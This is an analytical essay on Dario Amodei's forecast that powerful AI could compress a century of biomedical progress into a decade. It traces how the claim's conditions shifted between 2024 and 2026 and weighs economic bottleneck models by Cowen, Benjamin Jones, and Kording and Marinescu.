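# Dario Amodei's forecast of a century of progress in a decade from powerful AI

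## What Amodei forecast and how the claim has changed since 2024

Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models. Before working on AI, he earned a doctorate in biophysics at Princeton, held a postdoctoral post at Stanford, and worked on methods for measuring the proteins in cells and on probes for studying small groups of neurons. In October 2024 he published an essay on the good that AI might do. Its best-known claim is that AI could bring 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within 5 to 10 years. He has repeated the claim since then, most recently to prospective buyers of Anthropic's shares, but its wording has changed.

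### The essay and its definition of powerful AI

Before *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei had mostly talked in public about AI's dangers. The essay gives his reasons. He expected market forces to deliver many of the benefits anyway, whereas the risks depended on what people chose to do. He disliked the prophetic tone and science-fiction trappings of much writing about advanced AI. He also worried that an AI company praising AI comes across as a propagandist, and thought it bad for anyone's soul to spend too much time "talking your book". He still wrote the essay because he thought people needed hope as well as fear. He called its contents guesses that "could very easily be wrong" and offered them as a "starting prompt" for a group of experts who would do the job better.

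Amodei begins with a definition. He avoids the usual term, artificial general intelligence, which he finds imprecise and loaded with hype, and writes of "powerful AI" instead. By this he means a system with six properties:

1. It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, among them biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing. It can prove unsolved theorems and write extremely good novels.
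2. It can use every channel open to a person working remotely (text, audio, video, mouse, keyboard, the internet), and it does so with more skill than the most capable humans.
3. It can take on a task that lasts hours, days or weeks and carry it out alone, asking for clarification where a good employee would.
4. It has no body, but it can control existing tools, robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.
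5. The computers that trained it can run millions of copies of it, each taking in information and acting at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.
6. The copies can work separately on unrelated tasks or collaborate as people do, perhaps with some groups specially trained for particular work.

Amodei summarizes the list as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". The number of systems matters as much as their intelligence, because one system that outthinks a Nobel laureate would only add one more laureate to the world. He imagines a population of them, each working many times faster than a person, whose owner can assign them any problem that can be worked on through a computer. He does not think even this country could do everything at once, because cells would still take time to grow, and he lists several other things that more intelligence cannot speed up.

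### The forecast and its conditions

Amodei predicts that AI of this kind will let biology and medicine make in 5 to 10 years the progress that human biologists would otherwise have made in the next 50 to 100. He calls this the "compressed 21st century". Both the low figures (50 years of progress in 5) and the high figures (100 years in 10) imply a tenfold speed-up.

The prediction has two conditions that people who quote it often omit. First, the 5 to 10 years begin only when powerful AI exists. Amodei wrote that this could happen as early as 2026 or take much longer, and then set the question of timing aside. Second, he said he was describing the world "if everything goes right", so the forecast would not apply if there were a war, an AI that worked against its makers, or any of the other disasters he worries about.

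The forecast is also hard to test because it compares progress with what human biologists would have achieved without AI, which nobody can observe once the AI is at work. Amodei instead looks back at what the 20th century achieved, or asks what "10 CRISPRs and 50 CAR-Ts" would bring. CRISPR is a method of editing genes, and CAR-T therapy reprograms a patient's immune cells to attack a cancer. These comparisons convey the scale of the progress he expects, but they hardly provide a way to test the forecast. He did once give dates for his whole list of medical advances, writing that on an aggressive timeline they might all be in place 7 to 12 years after the essay, which means between 2031 and 2036.

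Amodei's essay covers five areas: biology and physical health, neuroscience and mental health, economic development and poverty, peace and governance, and work and meaning. He gives no probabilities for any of them, so a ranking of his confidence has to be based on his wording, but he is fairly open about where he feels confident.

Amodei is most confident about biology, where the compressed century is his "basic prediction" and he hedges mostly about details. He is nearly as confident about neuroscience, applying the whole argument there "for the same reasons", though he admits that he is no expert in psychiatric disease. He is less confident about growth and inequality than about inventing new technology, because economies are complicated, officials can be corrupt and people may refuse a treatment that works. He is still optimistic about getting medicines to poor countries, and guesses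 that perhaps half of the health benefits could reach even the poorest within 5 to 10 years. But he is "hopeful, though not confident" about economic growth, and calls 20% annual growth in the developing world a "dream scenario".

Governance ranks lowest on the scale. Amodei sees "no strong reason" to think that AI by its nature favours democracy or peace, and he calls the triumph of liberal democracy "perhaps not even likely". Work and meaning does not really fit on the scale, because he finds that question harder than the others but is no more pessimistic about it. He says he keeps the section short because he has no clear answers.

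### The restatements of 2025 and 2026

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2025, Amodei picked the boldest item from the medical list. TechSpot quoted him telling a panel that "a doubling of the human lifespan is not at all crazy" as something humans might achieve in a hundred years of biology, and that if AI could accelerate that work, "we may be able to get that in five to ten years". He presented this as a conditional possibility, but was less clear about when the five to ten years would start. He said the enabling technologies were perhaps two or three years away, which suggests that he was still counting from their arrival, but a listener could easily miss this. TechSpot missed it and mocked him for expecting Americans to live to almost 155 before the end of 2030.

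A year later, Amodei (2026) published *The Adolescence of Technology*, a companion essay about the dangers. It repeated the six-part definition and put powerful AI perhaps one to two years away, though possibly much further. This is the most careful restatement of the forecast. He expected "a century of scientific and economic progress compressed into a decade" if people first deal with the risks that the rest of the essay describes. He added in a footnote that many of the consequences for society, good and bad, may come a few years after the technology does, a qualification missing from most short versions of the forecast.

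In that 2026 essay, Amodei also extended the compressed century from biology and medicine (including neuroscience), its scope in 2024, to science and the economy in general. He recalled having suggested that sustained growth of 10–20% a year "may be possible", without mentioning that he had been writing about the developing world or that the top figure had been a dream scenario.

Anthropic had also started to use the idea to introduce its own work. In Fortune's *Anthropic announces partnerships with Allen Institute and Howard Hughes Medical Institute* (2026), the compressed century is the background to two research agreements announced in February. The company had a more modest aim for its AI agents in those laboratories. They would take over slow analysis and coordination so that scientists could make the discoveries. In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, an interview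 from the same year, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel summarized Amodei as believing that the country of geniuses was "just a few years away".

In August 2026 Amodei wrote in a post that the promise of AI curing cancer had become a cliché, that most people thought it deceptive, and that the remedy was to actually cure cancer. He conceded that Anthropic had not yet delivered on its big promises and that critics were right to say so. He gave no date for a cure but hoped for impressive results in the coming years and "early glimmers" within months. Fidji Simo, who "disagrees with Dario on most things", called the point about delivering real breakthroughs "spot on", according to Benzinga's *ChronicleBio Cofounder Fidji Simo Says AI Could Transform Disease Treatment*.

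A possible first sign of this progress came on September 23, when Anthropic announced that Claude had found a previously unknown enzyme system in a large collection of DNA data. The announcement, *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (Anthropic, 2026), links to the biology section of the 2024 essay. Amodei added a forecast when he shared the news. Mion (2026), in *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade*, reported it as a prediction that AI could help cure most diseases within five to ten years. Sina's Chinese-language account, *Anthropic CEO：AI有望在未来10年内“治愈大多数疾病”* (2026), includes a condition that this might happen, hard as it sounds, if people apply AI at every stage of biomedical research and development. This condition concerns how widely laboratories and drug companies use AI, whereas the essay's condition concerned how capable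 the AI is. In both accounts, the forecast period starts on the day of the post.

Amodei made the bluntest version of the claim in a roadshow video, a presentation for possible investors, which Anthropic released on November 10 as it prepared to sell shares to the public for the first time. *Can AI cure cancer?* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as saying that cancer, Alzheimer's disease, heart disease and mental illness "will be relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade". He adds "if we do this right" in his next sentence, but that condition applies to an "age of miracles", not to the ten years. In their letter to the same investors, the founders are more cautious. They write that AI is "potentially curing" such diseases and could "bring cures for major diseases within reach".

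EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Could Make Four Diseases Less Intractable* pointed out that Amodei had also given the four diseases different prospects in 2024. He had expected some rare cancers to persist and existing Alzheimer's damage to be hard to undo, and for heart disease he had written only of better treatment. TechSpot's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei uses IPO pitch to promise AI will eliminate cancer* (2026) puts the video at around 42 minutes, so the passage was a small part of it, but it was the part that drew attention, much of it scornful.

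Putting calendar years on each version makes the drift easier to see.

| Occasion | What starts the clock | Years implied | Condition attached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essay, October 2024 | Powerful AI, 2026 at the earliest | 2031–2036, or later | Everything goes right |
| Davos, January 2025 | Unclear; enabling technologies two or three years off | 2032–2038, counting from those technologies | AI is able to accelerate biology |
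| Second essay, January 2026 | Powerful AI, perhaps one to two years off | A decade ending in 2037–2038, or later | People deal with the risks first |
| Post, August 2026 | Nothing | None | None |
| Post, September 2026 | The day of the post | 2031–2036 | AI at every stage of research and development |
| Video, November 2026 | The day of the video | Before November 2036 | "If we do this right", in the next sentence |

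The dates have hardly changed. The September post gives the same window as the aggressive timeline of 2024, and the video's forecast has the same end date. But in 2024 those dates were the early end of a range that extended later if powerful AI was delayed, and by the autumn of 2026 they had become the forecast itself. On a charitable reading, Amodei thinks that powerful AI is arriving about now and that the forecast period has in effect begun. If so, the models of late 2026 should fit his definition of powerful AI.

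### How far the models of late 2026 fit the definition

Amodei noted in 2024 that AI systems could already read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in about twenty, which is within the range of 10 to 100 times human speed that he gave for powerful AI.

AI models can now mostly handle long tasks, at least in software. In January 2026 Amodei cited a measurement by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, in which Claude Opus 4.5 could do about four hours of human work with 50% reliability. Current models do better, and often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, though people still tend to supervise projects lasting weeks.

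The enzyme discovery is a fair test of several other properties because it is the kind of work the forecast covers. Bassi (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System* that researchers set around 950 agents to search a huge DNA database and that the AI made the find mostly on its own. So copies can already divide up a scientific job. The 950 agents are less than a thousandth of a million, but the definition requires only that the hardware be able to run millions of copies, and Amodei expected computing clusters of that size by about 2027. Anthropic also built a laboratory for the project, but it describes agents that collaborate with humans at every step, which falls short of a system that runs the experiments through a computer.

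Today's models have nearly all the channels a remote worker has, but they don't outperform the most capable humans in all of them, and they are noticeably weaker with images than with text or code.

Intelligence is the remaining property and the hardest to judge. AI systems have now proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, which satisfies one of Amodei's own examples, and the evidence in programming is nearly as strong. But he specified superiority across most relevant fields, and biology is the one that matters here. The best example in biology is an enzyme system whose function Anthropic's own scientists do not know. Hunt (2026) reported in October, in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, that a dispute over it soon broke out. There is also no agreed test for being smarter than a Nobel laureate, so two people could look at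 the same models and disagree by years about when the forecast period began.

On a strict reading, the compressed century has not started. If powerful AI arrives in 2028, the later of the two years that Amodei's January estimate implies, the compressed century would finish between 2033 and 2038 under the rule he set out in 2024. The later part of that range is after the date he gave investors.

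## Five things that limit what more intelligence can achieve

Amodei expects the results from a country of geniuses to fall somewhere between wiping out disease within weeks and spending most of its time waiting for laboratory results. His reasoning borrows from economics, where labour, land and capital are called factors of production. The marginal return to a factor is the extra output from adding a bit more of it while everything else stays fixed. Amodei gives the example of an air force, which needs both planes and pilots. If every plane already has a pilot, hiring more pilots achieves almost nothing. He wants people to think about intelligence in the same way, by asking how much being smarter helps with a given task, and how soon.

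Amodei uses the idea to reject two extreme views. One is that a superior intelligence would keep improving itself, solve every scientific and practical problem almost at once, and transform the world within seconds or days. He replies that even geniuses would have to build hardware and wait for experiments. The other is that data and social obstacles already set the pace of progress, so intelligence beyond the human level would add very little. He finds this equally implausible, because a large group of very smart people would clearly speed up work on many problems, especially if they could run experiments as well as analyse the results.

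In a footnote, Amodei adds that the economist Tyler Cowen and the political writer Matt Yglesias have raised the worry that extra intelligence would add little, though he doubts that either fully believes it. Yglesias is an odd choice, since he also reviewed a draft of the essay. Two months before it appeared, Yglesias (2024), in *What the AI debate is really about*, described other people's skepticism, writing that most who dismiss AI's dangers are really "superintelligence skeptics" who argue about AI just as they argued about crypto or mobile phones. By February 2026 he was complaining of writer's block because he had "no idea if everything is about to change". The economist Brad DeLong is closer to the view Amodei had in mind. DeLong (2026), in *Reacting to Matt Yglesias's Confession that A.I. Progress Is Giving Him Writer's Block*, expected AI to matter more than Bitcoin has, but saw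 no evidence that it would rapidly overturn society.

### The five limiting factors

Amodei's first limiting factor is the speed of the outside world. Cells and animals grow at a fixed rate, so experiments on them take a certain amount of time however intelligent the experimenter is. Working with hardware, materials and people also involves delays. These delays add up when each experiment builds on the last (serial dependence). If ten one-month experiments must run in sequence, they take ten months, even with a million copies of an AI available. A large project such as developing a cancer cure may therefore have a minimum duration that more intelligence can't shorten.

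Extra intelligence can also be useless when data is lacking. Particle physicists have plenty of ingenious theories, but accelerators produce too little data to choose between them. Amodei doubts that superintelligent physicists would do drastically better, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.

Amodei uses "intrinsic complexity" to mean that some systems are unpredictable or chaotic. His example is the three-body problem, the motion of three objects under one another's gravity. Small errors grow exponentially in a chaotic system, so he thinks even an incredibly powerful AI could predict only slightly further ahead than people can today.

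*You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023) shows why with a simpler system, a ball bouncing between three round disks on a frictionless table. If two possible paths of the ball are a tiny distance apart when they reach a disk, they strike its curved edge at slightly different angles and leave in different directions. If the disk has radius R and the next disk is a distance L away, each bounce multiplies the gap between the paths by at least 2L/R, which is 5 for a radius of 2 cm and a distance of 5 cm.

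Now suppose that someone can measure the ball's starting position to within 0.1 mm, about the width of a hair. The error grows to 0.5 mm after one bounce and 12.5 mm after three. After the fourth it is over 6 cm, far larger than a disk, and the prediction is worthless. An error the size of an atom (10⁻¹⁰ m) is a million times smaller, but it grows to 2.4 cm by the twelfth bounce, when nobody can say whether the ball will hit the next disk or miss it. So measuring a million times more precisely buys only eight more bounces. In general, the number of predictable bounces is

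log(largest tolerable error ÷ starting error) ÷ log 5,

which means that each further bounce requires a measurement five times as precise as before. Heninger points out that quantum mechanics rules out going much beyond atomic precision in any case, so this ceiling applies to any intelligence whatever.

*How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* explains that weather forecasters have a similar problem because they have few observations compared with the number of ways the atmosphere can vary. The same may be true of forecasts about human societies.

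Amodei's fourth factor is constraints from humans. People could do many things faster by breaking laws, harming others or disrupting society, but an AI that shared human values would not want to. He thinks some of the rules and habits it would respect are inefficient or even harmful. He says regulation or misplaced fears have greatly limited the effect of nuclear power, supersonic flight and elevators, though all three work well.

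Finally, physical laws set limits. Nothing travels faster than light, and stirred pudding cannot be unstirred. Chips become unreliable if they have too many transistors per square centimetre, and erasing one bit of information takes a certain minimum of energy. Today's chips are still far from that minimum. On LessWrong, a forum where many readers expect very rapid AI progress, one reader of Amodei's essay estimated that Nvidia's A100 chip uses roughly ten million times as much energy. Other readers discussed reversible computing, which undoes intermediate steps instead of erasing them and could in principle go below the minimum for much of a calculation.

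### Cowen's case for slow change

Cowen replied to the essay in the month it came out with *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), a post on Marginal Revolution, the blog he co-writes. He agreed with much of the essay but thought that "human imperfections, and current institutional and legal constraints" would slow things down more than Amodei expects. In an interview with Patel recorded at a conference that autumn, he argued that when a lot more intelligence arrives, the other constraints become more binding and "the marginal value of more and more IQ or intelligence goes down". As an example, he pointed out that most of sub-Saharan Africa still has no reliable clean water, although "the intelligence required for that is not scarce". Amodei makes the same point with his air force comparison, but Cowen expects the other constraints to be tighter.

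Cowen (2025), in *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, extends the argument to medicine. If AI produced good drug ideas ten times as fast, the US drug regulator would become the constraint until it learned to approve drugs faster. He also expects humans to be the weakest members of any team that includes AI, and to waste most of the AI's extra intelligence. New technologies have spread more slowly than even sophisticated observers expected. Electricity arguably took up to forty years to spread, though Cowen thinks AI will be faster. He says he trusts AI researchers on what AI will be able to do, but relies on people who study the spread of technology to judge how long it will take to matter.

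Cowen estimates that AI will add about half a percentage point to economic growth each year, which he calls "very much a guess". He repeated that figure in a May 2026 talk, described in New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026), saying AI would raise growth from about 2% to about 2.5%. He says this would transform the world over 30 to 40 years, but after 40 years the economy would be only about 22% larger than without AI. Some other economists who expect bottlenecks are less pessimistic. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) consider 4–5% growth a reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years.

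Cowen and Amodei disagree more clearly about medicine. Cowen suggested that developing a drug might take 10 years instead of 20, with clinical trials and regulation still at the end. That would double the speed, while Amodei forecasts a tenfold increase.

Patel pressed Cowen on whether bottlenecks could offset the benefit of so much talent. He said that China grew by around 10% a year for decades, and that any company would grow faster with a thousand more copies of its best employee. Cowen replied that China had started from an income of about $200 per person. He agreed that the world could never have reached today's output with a tenth of its people, but he wasn't sure that doubling the population would noticeably change the growth rate. He called this "oddly asymmetric" and hard to accept intuitively. It is hard to accept, and he offered little evidence for it beyond an analogy with companies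 that shrink and then collapse. His clean-water example is much stronger, because what is missing there plainly isn't intelligence.

### Chollet's upper bound on intelligence

Cowen and Amodei both assume that intelligence can keep increasing, but disagree about how much the increase would achieve. François Chollet, an AI researcher who designs tests of machine reasoning, thinks intelligence may already be close to a maximum. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series*, he defined intelligence in 2019 as "skill-acquisition efficiency on unknown tasks", meaning how quickly someone can learn a new skill. In March 2026 he described it as "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound", meaning an efficiency that has a maximum, as an engine's does. He argued that becoming more intelligent is like making a ball rounder rather than a tower taller, and a ball that is already nearly round has little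 room to improve. He conceded that individual humans are not quite at the limit and that machines will be faster and have better memories, but he thought people could get most of those advantages from external tools.

Alex Towell, in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, agrees that intelligence is not a single quantity like height, but thinks the rest of Chollet's claim is mostly wrong. Noah Smith, an economics writer, is more sympathetic in his newsletter Noahpinion, having made a similar guess a year earlier. The mathematician Terence Tao seems superhuman when he talks about mathematics, but sounds like a fairly smart ordinary person when he talks about where to have lunch, possibly because nobody could be much better at choosing lunch. Smith also quotes the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that many real-world tasks have an "irreducible error" from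 randomness, and that humans are already close to it. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting elections.

On this view, AI should improve enormously at mathematics, where little is random, but only slightly at judging politics. The theorems that AI proved in 2026 are therefore consistent with this view, although they suggest that the best human mathematicians were well below any maximum level of ability.

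Smith still expects large gains even if Chollet is right, for reasons that have little to do with how clever a single AI is:

- People can make more copies of an AI by building more data centres, whereas the number of human minds depends on the birth rate.
- AI could learn a factory's unwritten tricks from cameras and sensors. Smith's example is the German company Zeiss, whose mirrors for chipmaking machines almost nobody can match, because the knowledge consists of many small techniques spread among its employees.
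- AI may be able to exploit what Smith calls "cloud laws", patterns too complicated for a person to grasp or explain. Language models, for instance, write fluently although linguists never found simple rules that would produce fluent text.

Adding copies of a pilot helps only if the air force is short of pilots. But Smith's reply shows that Chollet's bound is a smaller threat to Amodei's forecast than it might seem. Powerful AI has to be only somewhat smarter than a Nobel laureate, and much of the expected speed-up comes from having millions of fast copies. Slight improvements in intelligence could also matter. Gwern's *Complexity no Bar to AI* disputes a related claim, that hard computational problems will keep AI weak, and one of its arguments is that small advantages in intelligence can have disproportionate effects.

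### Which limits give way in the long run

If all five limits were permanent, they would probably rule out a tenfold speed-up. The forecast therefore depends on Amodei's claim that many of them loosen over time. He expects them to severely restrict what intelligence can achieve at first, then to matter less as AI finds more ways around them.

A shortage of data is probably the easiest limit to work around, because scientists can build new instruments. But a bigger particle accelerator takes years to build and needs a government willing to pay for it, so this solution is subject to two of the other limits. Amodei suggests that new methods might also reduce the need for slow experiments by letting researchers learn from cells in a dish what they now learn from live animals. Before relying on such a method, though, researchers would have to check its results against animals or patients, and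 that check would take as long as it does now.

Amodei imagines that AI could help loosen human constraints by improving the clinical trial system, creating jurisdictions where trials involve less bureaucracy, or making trials cheaper and less necessary. Cowen's objection is strongest here. He told Patel that opposition would grow once AI visibly began to change people's lives, which would tighten this limit in the long run.

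Chaos limits prediction no matter how intelligent the predictor is, but people can often avoid it. Heninger notes that professional pinball players catch the ball with the flippers and aim for ramps where its path is predictable, so they rarely need to know where it will be in twelve bounces. A biologist might likewise find a drug that pushes a complicated system in a useful direction without being able to predict everything the system does. If Smith's cloud laws exist, some systems that look chaotic may just be very complicated. Amodei accepts that physical laws are absolute.

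One slow step that can't be skipped may be enough to limit progress. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* argues that even if AI summarized every scientific paper, humans would still have to pipette fluids and wait for approvals before anyone could write the next one. Programmable Mutter's *The engineer as magus* applies this argument to Amodei, who is confident that science can get around its bottlenecks. Amodei's answer is that AI will run or direct nearly the whole research process, including laboratory work, which would take care of the pipetting but not the approvals.

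Amodei writes that the key question is "how fast it all happens and in what order", but his list of limits isn't enough to answer it. Someone could accept all five factors, agree that most will eventually loosen, and still expect the century of progress to take thirty years. His figure of 5 to 10 years has to come from his judgment about particular fields, above all biology.

### AI that improves AI

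Amodei discusses AI building better AI in a footnote. He thinks this will probably happen but will matter less than people imagine. He expects AI to keep getting smarter quickly, while the other limiting factors still determine the pace of science outside AI. By January 2026 he thought AI might be "only 1–2 years away" from building its successor without human help, in a passage from his later essay that Glenn Lockwood highlighted in his notes. This is compatible with the footnote, which is about the effects of self-improvement, not its date.

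Several LessWrong readers of Amodei's essay thought the footnote far too brisk. One saw no reason for progress to stop at AI slightly smarter than the best humans, and objected that the essay leaves out systems that are radically smarter and more numerous. Such systems might multiply energy production and build computers a million times more efficient, which could provide enough computation to solve problems that now look intractable. Another asked how anyone could be confident that a given bottleneck is unavoidable when AI would give it more thought than civilization has ever given any topic. A third suggested that AI would soon develop nanotechnology, or at least humanoid robots, and that robots alone could speed up experiments at least tenfold.

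The argument about unprecedented amounts of thought is a good reason not to treat Amodei's limits as permanent. It is a weaker reason to expect them to disappear within a few years, because developing nanotechnology would itself require experiments, and robots cannot make cells divide faster.

Fast change might not require self-improving AI. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* argues that AI that can do people's jobs would set off several feedback loops, only one of which involves better AI algorithms. The others could still speed up social change by 10 or even 100 times, but over 5 to 20 years instead of a few months. The lower end of that estimate is close to Amodei's own.

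An Anthropic employee in the LessWrong discussion thought Amodei might have a different reason for predicting a moderate pace: most people don't want their world to change faster. In another footnote, Amodei writes that the pace he describes is "probably close to the limits" of what society can absorb without extreme turbulence. The employee gave odds of 30–40% that far more extreme technologies, such as nanotechnology and structures that capture most of a star's energy, would arrive within the same 5 to 10 years.

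## How economists calculate the effect of bottlenecks

Amodei put no numbers on his five limiting factors. The economist Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, uses Amodei's phrase "marginal returns to intelligence" and shows how to calculate these returns. He imagines a laboratory with a fixed budget and asks how much faster it would make progress if AI became better at research or took over more of it. He also calculates what it would take to make progress ten times faster, the speed-up that Amodei forecasts. Jones chose that target because the Industrial Revolution raised economic growth by 10 to 20 times.

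### The model and its three quantities

In the model, research consists of many tasks, such as choosing a question, running an experiment or analysing the results. People can do all of them and machines can do some. "Machines" here include microscopes and centrifuges as well as AI. The rate of progress depends mainly on three quantities:

- the share of research tasks that machines do
- how good the machines are at those tasks, on average
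- bottleneck strength, θ, which is how far the worst-performed tasks hold back the whole.

In plain notation,

rate of progress = A × (average of r^θ over all tasks)^(1/θ).

Here r is the amount of work done on a task, which equals the number of people or machines assigned to it times their productivity. A stands for everything else that affects progress, including how hard the remaining problems are. The laboratory divides its budget among the tasks to make progress as fast as possible, and uses a machine only where the machine does more work per dollar than a person.

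The value of θ determines which kind of average the formula gives. Suppose that a project has two equally important tasks and a machine makes one of them a million times as fast. If θ = 1, the formula gives the ordinary average, and the project goes about 500,000 times as fast. If θ = 0, it gives the geometric mean, and the project goes 1,000 times as fast. If θ = −1, it gives the harmonic mean, and the project doesn't quite double its speed. Similarly, a traveller who covers the first half of a walk instantly still needs half the original time to finish it.

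Jones assumes that θ is negative and uses −1 for most of his examples.

### What perfect machines could achieve

Labour accounts for about two thirds of research spending in the United States and other rich countries, so Jones assigns the remaining third to machines. This overstates the machines' share, because that third also pays for buildings and materials. He calculates that if machines became infinitely good at the tasks they already do, progress would be only 2.25 times as fast.

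That figure combines two equal effects. Machine tasks now cost practically nothing, so the laboratory can spend its whole budget on people instead of two thirds of it, which buys 1.5 times as much human work. The machine tasks also stop dragging down the average, which multiplies progress by another 1.5. The same reasoning gives a short formula for any case in which AI is perfect and θ is −1:

largest possible speed-up = 1 ÷ h²,

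where h is the share of today's research budget that pays for tasks the AI leaves unimproved. All of Jones's main examples follow from it.

| What the AI does perfectly | Share of budget on unimproved tasks (h) | Largest speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| All the tasks that machines do now | 2/3 | 2.25 times |
| Half of the tasks that machines do now | 5/6 | 1.44 times |
| All machine tasks and 25% of human tasks | 1/2 | 4 times |
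| All machine tasks and 90% of human tasks | 1/15 | 225 times |

The 1.44 is probably the better guide to what smarter AI would do if it took over no new tasks, because a computer can't do a centrifuge's work, however intelligent it is. The two larger figures assume that every research machine, including centrifuges, becomes perfect. Jones warns that they would be further out of reach if other equipment stayed as it is. By his formula, if half of machine spending goes on equipment that AI can't improve, an AI that takes over 90% of human tasks speeds up progress by at most 18 times instead of 225. Even an AI that did all the human tasks would speed it up by at most 36 times.

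### What a tenfold speed-up requires

For a tenfold speed-up, 1 ÷ h² has to equal 10, so h must be about 0.32. People's tasks currently take up two thirds (0.67) of the budget. People can therefore keep at most 0.32 ÷ 0.67, or about 47%, of those tasks, and AI has to take over the other 53%, which Jones rounds to half. If AI takes over less than that, the remaining human tasks keep the speed-up below tenfold, however much the machines improve.

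Just above the threshold, machines still have to become far more productive to speed up research tenfold. Jones assumes that machines do half of all research tasks today. If AI takes over 55% of the tasks humans still do, machines must become about 1,000 times as productive as they are now. The requirement falls to roughly 100 times at 60%, roughly 10 times at 80%, and less than 5 times at 100%. A laboratory that wants to go ten times faster therefore gains far more from AI that can do a wider range of tasks than from AI that is better at the tasks it already does.

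Jones applies this result to Amodei's "country of geniuses". The geniuses would make machines vastly more productive, but they would not deliver a tenfold speed-up if more than half of human research tasks can't be done by computer. Amodei replies that AI will direct nearly all research, which in Jones's terms means that people will keep very few tasks. Amodei's forecast depends much more on that claim than on whether AI is smarter than a Nobel laureate.

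The threshold applies to one field at a time. Jones expects a superintelligence to speed up pure mathematics or software design enormously, because nearly all the tasks are mental, but thinks it might speed up drug development only modestly. He adds that bottlenecks are probably nested, because an economy needs progress in many fields at once, and slow fields limit the total just as slow tasks limit a single project. Health works the same way, since a person cured of heart disease can still die of cancer.

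### How strong the bottlenecks are

All these figures depend heavily on θ. To make a tenfold speed-up possible, AI would need to take over about 30% of human research tasks if bottlenecks are weaker (θ = −1/2), and about 70% if they are stronger (θ of about −2.3).

Jones's main evidence for a θ of −1 comes from a study of research teams. Jones and Ahmadpoor (2019) used citations to measure the impact of individual scientists and inventors, then examined how team members' scores combine into the impact of their joint work. A team's impact depended more on its less-cited members than on its most-cited ones, and was typically close to the harmonic average of its members' scores. They analysed hundreds of fields separately and found a negative θ in every one, with a median of about −1.

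That is good evidence that a brilliant colleague can't fully make up for a weak one, but the result may not carry over to machines. The study measured differences between scientists on the same team, which are much smaller than a millionfold. It also found that researchers tend to team up with others of similar impact, so the data probably included few very unequal teams. Jones thinks the same analytic principles apply to machines, which may be right, but nobody has estimated θ for research by changing the quality of the machines.

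He proposes doing this with AI benchmarks. PaperBench, for example, tests whether an AI can replicate 20 machine-learning papers and divides the work into 8,316 separately graded tasks. Researchers could improve or worsen the AI's performance on some tasks and see how much of the whole replication succeeds.

Jones also points out that his computer takes a minute to invert the matrix for a large statistical analysis, which would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economists have not come to understand the economy millions of times faster. He takes this as a strong sign that θ is low. But speeding up a small task would have a small effect even if bottlenecks were much weaker. If matrix inversion made up 1% of the work and θ were 0, a millionfold improvement would speed up economics by only about 15%. The example rules out the ordinary average, but it can't show whether θ is 0 or −1. The difference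 matters because at θ = 0 there is no ceiling on what better machines can achieve.

Business spending on computers is more informative. If computers could easily stand in for everything else, people should have devoted more of the economy to them as they became cheaper. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) reports that computers' share of income in American business rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%, even though computing power has grown enormously. (This Jones is Charles Jones of Stanford, not Benjamin Jones.) An economist would expect this pattern if θ is below zero. Jones and Tonetti use a bottleneck strength equivalent to a θ of about −2.3, based on studies of how easily capital replaces labour. If research works the same way, the 70% threshold applies to Amodei's forecast rather than the 53% one.

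### Intelligence and physical work

Benjamin Jones lets AI take over any human task in principle. In the Brookings working paper *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, Kording and Marinescu (2025) distinguish more sharply between tasks that can be done remotely and tasks that require a physical presence. One of them comes from AI and the other from economics, and they hoped to turn a dispute about outcomes into one about measurable quantities.

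They call anything that acts on the physical world an effector, such as an arm or an excavator's shovel. Intelligence helps people use effectors with less waste. Once the shovel is digging as fast and accurately as its motor allows, a more intelligent controller adds nothing. Surgery and classroom teaching also count as physical work in this scheme, although both require a lot of thought.

Their production function combines the output of a physical sector, P, with that of an intelligence sector, I:

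output = [τ × P^ρ + (1 − τ) × I^ρ]^(1/ρ).

This is the same kind of average as before, with ρ in place of θ and τ as the weight on physical work. If ρ is negative, the two sectors are complements, so each is worth more when the other is plentiful. Then, as I grows without limit, its term in the formula vanishes and output approaches a ceiling set by P.

Suppose the two sectors have equal weight, both start at 1, and ρ is −1. Ten times as much intelligence raises output from 1 to 1.82. A hundred times as much raises it to 1.98, and an infinite amount raises it to 2. Most of the benefit therefore comes early, and even enormous increases in intelligence after that add little. Kording and Marinescu call this intelligence saturation. If ρ were positive, so that virtual products could easily replace physical ones, output would have no ceiling.

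These economists have no direct measurement of ρ. They use a value from research on how manufacturers substitute between labour and capital, which is a reasonable starting point but weak evidence about whether, for example, a simulation can replace a laboratory experiment. Some of their other evidence for saturation is weaker. They cite a famous study of gifted children that tested and rejected two future Nobel laureates because their IQs were too low, but this is stronger evidence that IQ tests are flawed than that intelligence has limited value. They also cite 2024 surveys in which chatbots saved American workers about 1.4% of their time, but those chatbots could not do a day's work alone, as current agents often can.

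The economists' best historical comparison is information technology. The cost of computing halved roughly every two years for decades, but computers and software added no more than one percentage point to annual growth at their peak in the 1990s and 2000s, because people still needed everything else that production requires.

### Ideas that are harder to find

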